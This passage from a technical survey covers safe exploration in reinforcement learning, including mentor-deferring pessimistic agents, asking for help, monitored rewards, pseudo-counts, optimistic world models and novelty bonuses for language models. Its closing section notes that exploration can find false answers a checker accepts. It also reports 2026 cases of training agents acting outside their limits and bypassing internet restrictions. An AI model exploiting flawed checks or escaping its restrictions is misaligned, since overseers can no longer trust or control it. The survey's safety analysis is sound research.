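Suppose an agent is 97% sure that the left door is the correct one. If it averages over its beliefs, it values the left door at 0.97 and waiting at 0.9, so it goes left. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 also goes left, because the more likely world alone has more than 95% of the probability. With β = 0.98, it has to consider both worlds, so each door is worth 0 in the worst case and the agent waits.

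Pessimism alone would leave the agent waiting forever, so it sometimes hands control to the mentor. It draws a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, then calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. If those earnings exceed the agent's worst-case value plus a random amount, for example between 0 and 2, the mentor chooses the next action. At the doors, a mentor who takes the right one would earn 1, so the agent hands over control when the random amount is below 0.1, or in 5% of the steps on which it draws such a mentor. It also hands over control whenever its worst-case value is zero, which would be the case if the agent couldn't wait.

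Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's and that the probability that the agent hands control to the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. These results don't establish how long learning takes.

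The safety theorem covers any event E that a program can recognise within the time and memory allowed for the world models. The designer doesn't have to describe the event, or even think of it. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w),

the agent never causes E for the first time. Either the mentor does so first, or E never happens. Here w is the prior probability of the true world. The number c compares this with the prior probability of a "twin" world, which behaves exactly like the true one until E happens and then gives no reward ever again.

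In the proof, the twin and the true world predict every observation equally well until E happens, so no evidence before then can lower the twin's probability relative to the true world's. If β is close enough to 1, the twin always stays among the models the agent considers. Any action that causes E is then worth zero in the worst case, so the agent either prefers another action or hands control to the supervisor.

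The required β depends on the prior. If w is 1/1,000 and c is 1/100, a failure probability of at most 1% requires β = 0.9999999. With β = 0.99, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true world's probability rises before the agent takes over. If it rises to one half, β = 0.99995 is enough. But this early data can't raise c, because the twin predicts it just as well. The guarantee is usually weakest for complicated disasters, because an event that takes a long program to describe usually has a small c.

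The agent would also have to update its beliefs about an enormous set of worlds and search all policies for the one with the best worst case. This is feasible only for very simple sets of models, and Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal that practical methods might approximate. A more recent paper, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), adds a bound on how fast its agent learns. The agent's regret relative to the best of several mentors grows more slowly than the length of the run, and its optimising policy does not trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so. This paper also leaves runnable versions to future work.

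### Asking when nothing similar has come up

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of similarity instead of beliefs about the world. At each step, the agent receives an input, such as an X-ray, and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

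The agent can apply advice to new inputs under an assumption called local generalization. It treats inputs as points in n-dimensional space and says that if the agent reuses advice from one input at another, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between them. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the two spots must be represented as points far apart for the assumption to hold.

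This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a line from 0 to 1, with L = 1, and the line is divided into a million sections, each with its own correct action. A wrong action is riskiest in the middle of a section and carries no risk at its edges, which keeps the risk within the limit set by L. An agent that asks 100,000 times in 100 million steps learns nothing about at least 90% of the sections. If it guesses there, it acts wrongly about 45 million times, at an average risk of one in four million each time. Its chance of surviving the run is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's requests become an ever smaller share of the steps as the run gets longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1.

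They avoid this result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class too simple to fit arbitrary patterns of answers. The agent gives each policy in the class a weight, asks the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. To get each proposed action, it draws a policy according to these weights. Before taking the action, the agent finds the nearest earlier input where the mentor recommended the same action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor what to do.

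The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the regret from each one. Up to constants and logarithms, the agent makes T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes, and each adds T^(−2/(2n+1)) to the regret. In one dimension (n = 1), a million steps give 100 mistakes that add 0.0001 each, for a total regret of 0.01. The agent needs about 100,000 requests to keep regret this low.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to collecting reward in MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Regret here compares the reward the agent and the mentor each earn when they start in the same state and follow their own paths. If the agent takes the wrong door and the mentor takes the right one, the reward the agent loses therefore counts as regret at every later step, which it does not under γ-regret.

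The main step of the proof shows that an agent with a small enough total risk of catastrophe also collects nearly as much reward as the mentor. Suppose the agent's mistakes shift the probabilities of its next states by a total of 1% over a million steps. Its path then has almost the same distribution as the mentor's, so it loses at most about 1% of a million, or 10,000, in reward. Regret and the number of requests both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is about 32,000 for a million steps in one dimension (n = 1).

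The table compares the four results, without constants or logarithms.

| Method | Requirement for the supervisor | What carries advice over | Regret | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | A finite list of hypotheses | (1/(1 − γ))^(3/4), against the optimum | (1/(1 − γ))^(1/4) |
| Cohen and Hutter | Policy has positive prior probability | Beliefs about all world models | No rate; at least matches the mentor eventually | Probability goes to zero |
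| Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe only | Policy from a known, simple class | Distance between inputs | T^(−1/(2n+1)), against the mentor | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues, MDPs | Policy from a known, simple class | Distance between states | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), against the mentor | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

### Rewards that the agent cannot always see

A supervisor may score the agent's actions instead of demonstrating them. When the supervisor is absent, the task stays the same, but the agent no longer sees its rewards. Simone Parisi and colleagues introduced monitored MDPs in 2024 to describe this situation. A second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees each reward. The agent's actions can affect the monitor, for instance by switching on a sensor. Rewards the agent doesn't see still count towards the total.

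*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) adapts MBIE-EB to this problem. Its first change is to use separate bonuses for the environment's reward, the monitor's reward and the transitions. The bonus for the environment's reward shrinks only when the agent sees that reward.

This creates a problem if some rewards can never be seen, because their bonus never shrinks and an optimistic agent keeps returning to them. The second change therefore assigns the lowest possible value to any reward the agent has not yet seen. If that reward can never be seen, the agent ends up with the policy that is best in the worst case. It will avoid a path whose reward it can't see, even if that reward is high.

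This pessimism would also stop the agent from looking for rewards that are merely hard to see. The third change therefore sets aside some episodes for observing, in which the agent ignores the task and plans to uncover rewards it has never seen. Its planning uses an upper limit on the chance that another attempt will reveal a reward. After n failures, this limit is 1 − e^(−c/n). With c = 3, it is 26% after ten failures and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually gives up.

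Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy is more than ε worse than the best worst-case policy on at most about SAH/(ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ) steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of combined states and actions of the environment and the monitor, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If the monitor reveals rewards only 5% of the time, the bound is 20 times as large as if it always revealed them. The printed bound seems to lack a term, because under the theorem's settings about S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁵) episodes are set aside for observing, and the policy may be poor during them. The number of poor steps should therefore grow as S² unless ρ is below 1/S.

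The main experiment uses Bottleneck, a grid with gold bars worth 0.1, a treasure chest worth 1 and a snake worth −10. Some squares are also worth −10, but the agent can never observe this. A button switches on the monitor, which reveals the other rewards but subtracts 0.2 per step. Over 30 runs, the adapted algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, learned to go to the chest and avoid the hidden squares, even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time. With a correct model of the monitor from the start, it needed 30% fewer steps. The best earlier algorithm, Directed-E², kept visiting the hidden squares. Monitored MBIE-EB did better than Directed-E² in 43 of 48 test problems and about equally well in the other five.

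Part of the difference on Bottleneck comes from the starting values. Directed-E² starts with random reward estimates and never gets observations to correct them for the hidden squares. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would also converge to the right policy if it started from pessimistic estimates. They tuned the constants by hand for each problem, so the results don't test the theorem's settings. The hidden squares in Bottleneck were as bad as the agent assumed, so the test couldn't show what an agent loses by being pessimistic when an unseen reward is good.

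The algorithm can learn despite missing feedback, but it doesn't prevent harm. During observing episodes it deliberately visits squares whose rewards it has never seen, and it loses 10 each time it visits one whose reward is hidden. It also needs to visit every combination of environment and monitor state often enough, which *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes as infeasible in large problems.

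### When the supervisor or the agent is wrong

A supervisor's mistake can lead the agent to do more damage than the mistake itself did. Suppose a lever destroys a machine on 1% of pulls, and Kosoy's advisor pulls it once by accident without harm. The agent's hypotheses all assume that the advisor never pulls a dangerous lever, so this one pull rules out every hypothesis in which the lever is dangerous, including the true one. The agent may then keep pulling the lever until it destroys the machine. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee also stops covering any event once the mentor has caused it.

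Plaut and colleagues' guarantee still holds with an imperfect mentor, but it is weaker, because regret measures only how much worse the agent does than the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the run, the agent's chance is at most slightly higher. Plaut and colleagues argue that it may be better not to use such an agent if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

Cohen and Hutter warn that a supervisor who only watches the agent and steps in when something looks wrong may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. The same supervisor, acting alone, might never stumble into that sequence because it is too complicated. This favours agents that ask what the supervisor would do over agents that wait for an objection.

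The number of requests can make the method impractical. With ten dimensions instead of one, the rate for MDPs gives about 530,000 requests in a million steps, and the share of steps with a request falls to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds barely sublinear in such cases and suggest starting from recorded data, so that the mentor needn't cover the whole space. The models also assume that the answer arrives before the agent must act, which may be realistic in surgery but not for a car about to hit something.

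*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an agent that needed fewer interventions from a supervisor than earlier methods in simulated control tasks. The agent learns to detect and avoid states it cannot leave by itself, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table, and calls for help if it enters one. Because the help comes after the mistake, the method suits mistakes a supervisor can reverse, such as a dropped object, but not a crash.

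Another option is to do nothing when an input looks unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies agents that can abstain but have no mentor, on the grounds that a capable mentor can be too costly at scale. Such an agent can achieve sublinear expected regret if the inputs all come from one fixed distribution, but not if every input is far from anything familiar, because it then has no safe way to learn where acting would be beneficial.

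Asking and abstaining both require the agent to notice that a situation is new. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure distances between states perfectly. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still an open problem. If a robot's description of a floor leaves out whether it is wet, a wet floor can be at distance zero from a dry one where the mentor said to drive fast, so the robot drives fast without asking. Kosoy's agent can make the same error if the true world is missing from its list. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids it by considering every computable world, but a version that can run in practice must leave most of them out. Large neural networks have to estimate their own uncertainty by cruder means.

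## Carrying the methods over to neural networks

MBIE and UCRL2 rely on visit counts, so they need the same states to recur. Suppose the factory machine's agent sees a camera image instead of the labels Good, Slow and Broken. Light and dust make every image slightly different, so almost every state is new and has a count of zero. MBIE-EB's bonus is then at its maximum for every action, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) points out that count-based methods had therefore played no role in the recent successes of reinforcement learning, most of which relied on occasional random actions.

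A neural network can predict what will follow an image it has never seen because it has learned from similar ones, but it does not provide a count of the evidence behind the prediction. Researchers have tried several substitutes for this count, and most lose the guarantee.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues derive a count from a density model, a program that assigns each image a probability based on the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model were a table of counts, these would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives the pseudo-count

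N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If training on an image raises its probability from 0.010 to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 10. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is 99, because a model that hardly changes has presumably already been trained on many similar images.

The agent then receives a bonus as in MBIE-EB. The experiments used 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count, so the bonus is 0.5 for a new image and 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100. The best-known result came from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

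If the density model is a table, the pseudo-count equals the true count and MBIE-EB's bound still holds. Otherwise, Bellemare and colleagues prove only that the ratio of pseudo-count to true count converges, provided the model learns at a suitable rate. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced their simple density model with a neural network, which must also meet such conditions. For example, training on an image must never make it less probable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another early method, which maps states to hash codes and counts the codes.

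### Exploring too little or too much

A density model effectively groups similar states together. In *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018) study how this grouping affects MBIE-EB. If the agent learns about groups instead of states, the number of groups replaces S in the bound on mistakes. The bound grows as S², so grouping 10,000 states into 100 groups makes it 10,000 times smaller. But the policy may remain worse than optimal by an amount that depends on how much the states in a group differ.

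Pseudo-counts add a second error because they may not match the groups' true counts. If they are too low, the bonus stays large for too long and the agent explores too much. This problem is mild, since pseudo-counts at a quarter of the true values multiply the bound on mistakes by four.

Pseudo-counts that are too high do more damage, because the agent may drop a good action before it has enough data. By the study's formula, for the machine with three states, two actions, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, pseudo-counts 10% too high double the permitted failure probability to about 10%, and at 42% too high the guarantee is lost entirely. A larger bonus can compensate, but the designer has to know how much too high the pseudo-counts may be.

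Pseudo-counts can be far too high even when the grouping is perfect. Suppose a density model treats 100 images as interchangeable, and 900 of the agent's 1,000 observations belong to this group. Each image then has a pseudo-count of about 8,900, more than the total number of observations. The formula assumes that a new observation adds 1 to the count of one image, but the model spreads the observation over all 100. The probability of each image hardly changes, so the formula gives a high pseudo-count. The resulting bonus is less than a third of what the group's true count of 900 would give.

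In an example from Ali Taïga and colleagues, one action always earns 0.001, while the other earns 100 once in 10,000 tries, or 0.01 on average. An agent whose bonus shrinks too fast may settle for the first action. Training the density model twice on each observation gives enough information to correct the error, although the correction made no significant difference in the study's main test.

That test used a grid of nine rooms with a reward in the far corner and a density model that treated all squares in a room alike. In the first 10,000 steps, the agent with pseudo-counts collected more reward than one with true counts, because it did not have to try every action in every square. A bonus for new rooms doesn't help an agent find its way within a room, so the agent also needed frequent random actions and failed completely with too few.

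### Disagreement among networks

Another approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. This distinguishes uncertainty from lack of data from randomness in the environment. If a machine breaks down at random in half of all runs, networks with enough data will all predict a 50% chance of breakdown, even though the outcome of the next run is unpredictable. Where data are scarce, the networks extrapolate differently. The spread of their predictions can serve as an exploration bonus, or as a penalty in offline methods such as MOPO.

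The networks' predictions can also agree where there is no data. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks on separate clusters of data, and the networks' disagreement almost vanished between the clusters. In the factory, networks trained on runs at 30% and 70% speed might all give the same wrong prediction for 50%. An optimistic agent would then have no reason to explore that speed, and a pessimistic agent would have no reason to avoid it.

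One way to estimate uncertainty with neural networks is to add a fixed random function to each network's output. Training cancels this function where there are data, and what remains elsewhere measures the uncertainty. The designer chooses how quickly the function varies, which determines how far an observation counts as evidence about nearby inputs. SafeMDP needs a similar assumption about how fast safety can change with distance.

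Their algorithm, DEVOTE, applies this to the estimated value of each action instead of the next state. It also partly resets some of its networks at intervals, because a network can lose the ability to adapt after a series of changing exploration targets. In two of three tasks without rewards, DEVOTE reached more of the possible states than its rivals, and in the third it matched the best of them. These results are averages over five runs. One rival, random network distillation, gives a bonus wherever a network fails to predict the output of a fixed random network. It did better than undirected exploration in two of the tasks but failed in a maze. Diaz-Bone and colleagues do not prove a bound on exploration time or show that the uncertainty estimates are accurate.

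### Optimistic planning with learned dynamics

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) stays closer to UCRL2. Its algorithm, H-UCRL ("hallucinated upper confidence reinforcement learning"), is for systems whose states are lists of numbers, such as the joint angles of a robot. A learned model predicts a value μ for each number in the next state, with an uncertainty σ. The confidence set contains every model whose predictions stay within βσ of μ.

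Like UCRL2, H-UCRL chooses a favourable outcome along with each action. It does this by giving the planner extra, imaginary controls η between −1 and 1:

imagined next state = μ(s, a) + β · σ(s, a) · η.

If the model predicts a joint angle of 30 degrees and βσ is 5 degrees, the planner can choose any angle from 25 to 35 degrees. An ordinary planner can treat this choice as an extra control alongside the real actions, and the agent then carries out only the real actions.

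The regret bound requires that the intervals contain the truth with high probability, that the agent knows the reward function, and that every episode starts from a known state. Under these assumptions, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the model is a suitable Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error estimate to each prediction. The bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with episode length, because the imagined path can drift further from the real one at every step. If this factor doubles with each step, it is about 10¹⁵ for 50 steps. Curi and colleagues note that the intervals from neural networks are not generally accurate, although a further correction can improve them.

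The H-UCRL experiments used five networks and tasks with a penalty for movement. In one task, the agent had to swing up a pendulum and earned a reward only near the top. When the penalty was high enough, only H-UCRL learned to do this, and the other methods left the pendulum hanging. Posterior sampling probably failed because it follows one network for a whole episode, and there may be no single network that is optimistic at every step. H-UCRL can use the most favourable prediction at each step. Osband and Van Roy had criticised rectangular confidence sets for allowing this, but here it helped the agent explore.

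*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds an adversary to the same scheme. The agent picks its own policy optimistically and the adversary's policy pessimistically.

H-UCRL adds one imaginary control for every state variable. For a simulated humanoid with 67 state variables and 21 controls, the planner would choose 88 numbers at each step. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, avoid this by planning with the average prediction and adding λσ to the reward, much as MBIE-EB replaces MBIE's confidence balls with a bonus. In their tests, H-UCRL took about three times as much computing time as SOMBRL. They prove sublinear regret for common Gaussian processes, and where the two methods' bounds are comparable, theirs is smaller by a factor exponential in the length of an episode.

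The proof requires a particular λ, but the researchers tune it in practice. Their larger experiments also use neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one experiment, a radio-controlled car learned a parking manoeuvre with a drift in 20 real-world trials. Without the bonus, the same method succeeded in one of five attempts, and in the other four the car learned to stay where it was. The bonus made little difference in most of the tasks with camera images.

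Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, do without uncertainty estimates. They train the model to fit the data and, to a small extent, to predict high rewards:

maximise α · (expected reward in the model) + (average log-probability of the data).

UCRL2 looks for the most rewarding model within a fixed distance of the data, while this method subtracts a penalty for distance from the data. The idea dates from 1982, and in small problems it leads to an optimal policy if α shrinks towards zero slowly enough. The main experiments use a constant α of 0.0001. Mete and colleagues leave a proof for the practical version to future work.

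On Atari100K, a test with 26 games and about two hours of play in each, the reported average score rose from 97% to 153%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%. Nearly all of the increase comes from two games, Krull and Up N Down. In the other 24, the average gain is less than two percentage points. The median score in Krull fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few very good results must have raised the mean.

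The table summarises what is left of the guarantees.

| Method | Substitute for the confidence set | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | A count derived from a density model | MBIE-EB's, if the pseudo-counts stay close to the true counts |
| Disagreement among networks | The spread of their predictions | None in general |
| H-UCRL | Intervals around each predicted number | Sublinear regret for some Gaussian processes |
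| SOMBRL | A bonus for uncertain predictions | Sublinear regret for common Gaussian processes |
| Optimistic World Models | A model biased towards high reward | None for the practical version |
| DEVOTE | An estimate of uncertainty about values | None |

### Exploration bonuses for language models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) points out that the model can improve only on answers it has produced. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and writes 16 answers, there is a 0.16% chance that at least one is a success that training can reinforce.

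This may be why training often sharpens existing abilities without adding new ones. *OrderGrad* (2026) cites experiments by Yue and colleagues in which a trained model did better than the original with few attempts per problem, but the original solved more problems when both had enough attempts.

Optimism means something different here than in MBIE. When a language model writes an answer without using tools, the transitions are known, because each new word is added to the text. The uncertainty is about which kinds of answer will succeed. Most methods therefore add a bonus for unusual answers instead of searching for the most favourable plausible model, as MBIE does. Training from human preferences can come closer to the original idea, as in the optimistic version of Cen and colleagues' method.

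Counting is difficult because long answers almost never repeat. *CDE* (2025) tried converting answers into lists of numbers and counting how many fell into each cell of a grid, but the numbers did not separate different ways of reasoning well enough, so *CDE* uses signals of the model's uncertainty instead. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) bases its bonus on an answer's outcome, and *ExTra* (2026) measures how much answers differ in meaning.

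*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses the model's hidden state, the numbers inside the network as it writes. If h is the average hidden state for an answer and Σ is a matrix that sums up the answers in a batch, the novelty score is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h.

If every answer belonged to one of several unrelated types, this score would be about one divided by the number of answers of that type. It therefore extends counting to answers that are only partly alike. Such bonuses have strong guarantees in linear problems, but a language model's hidden states may not satisfy the linearity assumption.

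*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rescales these scores to an average of zero and adds a tenth of the result to the reward. An answer one standard deviation more unusual than average gains 0.1, and an answer one standard deviation less unusual loses 0.1. This bonus encourages variety, but it is not an upper limit on how good an answer might be. Unlike MBIE-EB's bonus, it also doesn't shrink on average as the model learns, because its average is always zero.

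Experiments have given mixed results. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained an agent that answers questions by searching documents, with a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The trained agent could solve four problems that the untrained model could not, but could no longer solve three that the untrained model could. Training without the bonus gave a larger gain. The untrained model already searched in many different ways, so the bonus may have added little.

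*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) found that a novelty bonus increased variety but made a model worse at general knowledge, which the mathematics reward does not measure. It proposes training two models, an explorer that receives the bonus and a student that learns only from the explorer's successful answers. On five mathematics tests with a small model, the student did better on average than a model trained by a standard method for four times as long.

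### Assumptions that fail for language-model agents

A language model that can browse websites or run programs does face unknown transitions, so the original theory might seem to apply again. But several of its assumptions fail:

- The agent does not know the full state. It sees the text of a web page but not the database behind it, so two identical pages can respond differently. As with the machine that was overdue for service, more data then make the agent confident in an average that is true of neither.
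- The reward may be wrong. The bounds concern the reward the agent receives, not the one its developers intended. If a checking program accepts some false answers, wider exploration makes the agent more likely to find them, and training then reinforces them.
- The dynamics change. Websites change and other agents respond to what this one does. Training also changes the network's hidden states, so the same text can receive a different novelty score later.
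- The uncertainty estimates are unreliable. Developers can correct them on familiar data, but exploration leads the agent to unfamiliar situations, where the correction may not hold.

Mistakes may also outlast an episode, because restarting the agent does not undo what it did to a real website or server. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after agents acted outside their limits, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 2026). These cases show that training can affect real systems, but they do not show that optimistic bonuses caused the behaviour.
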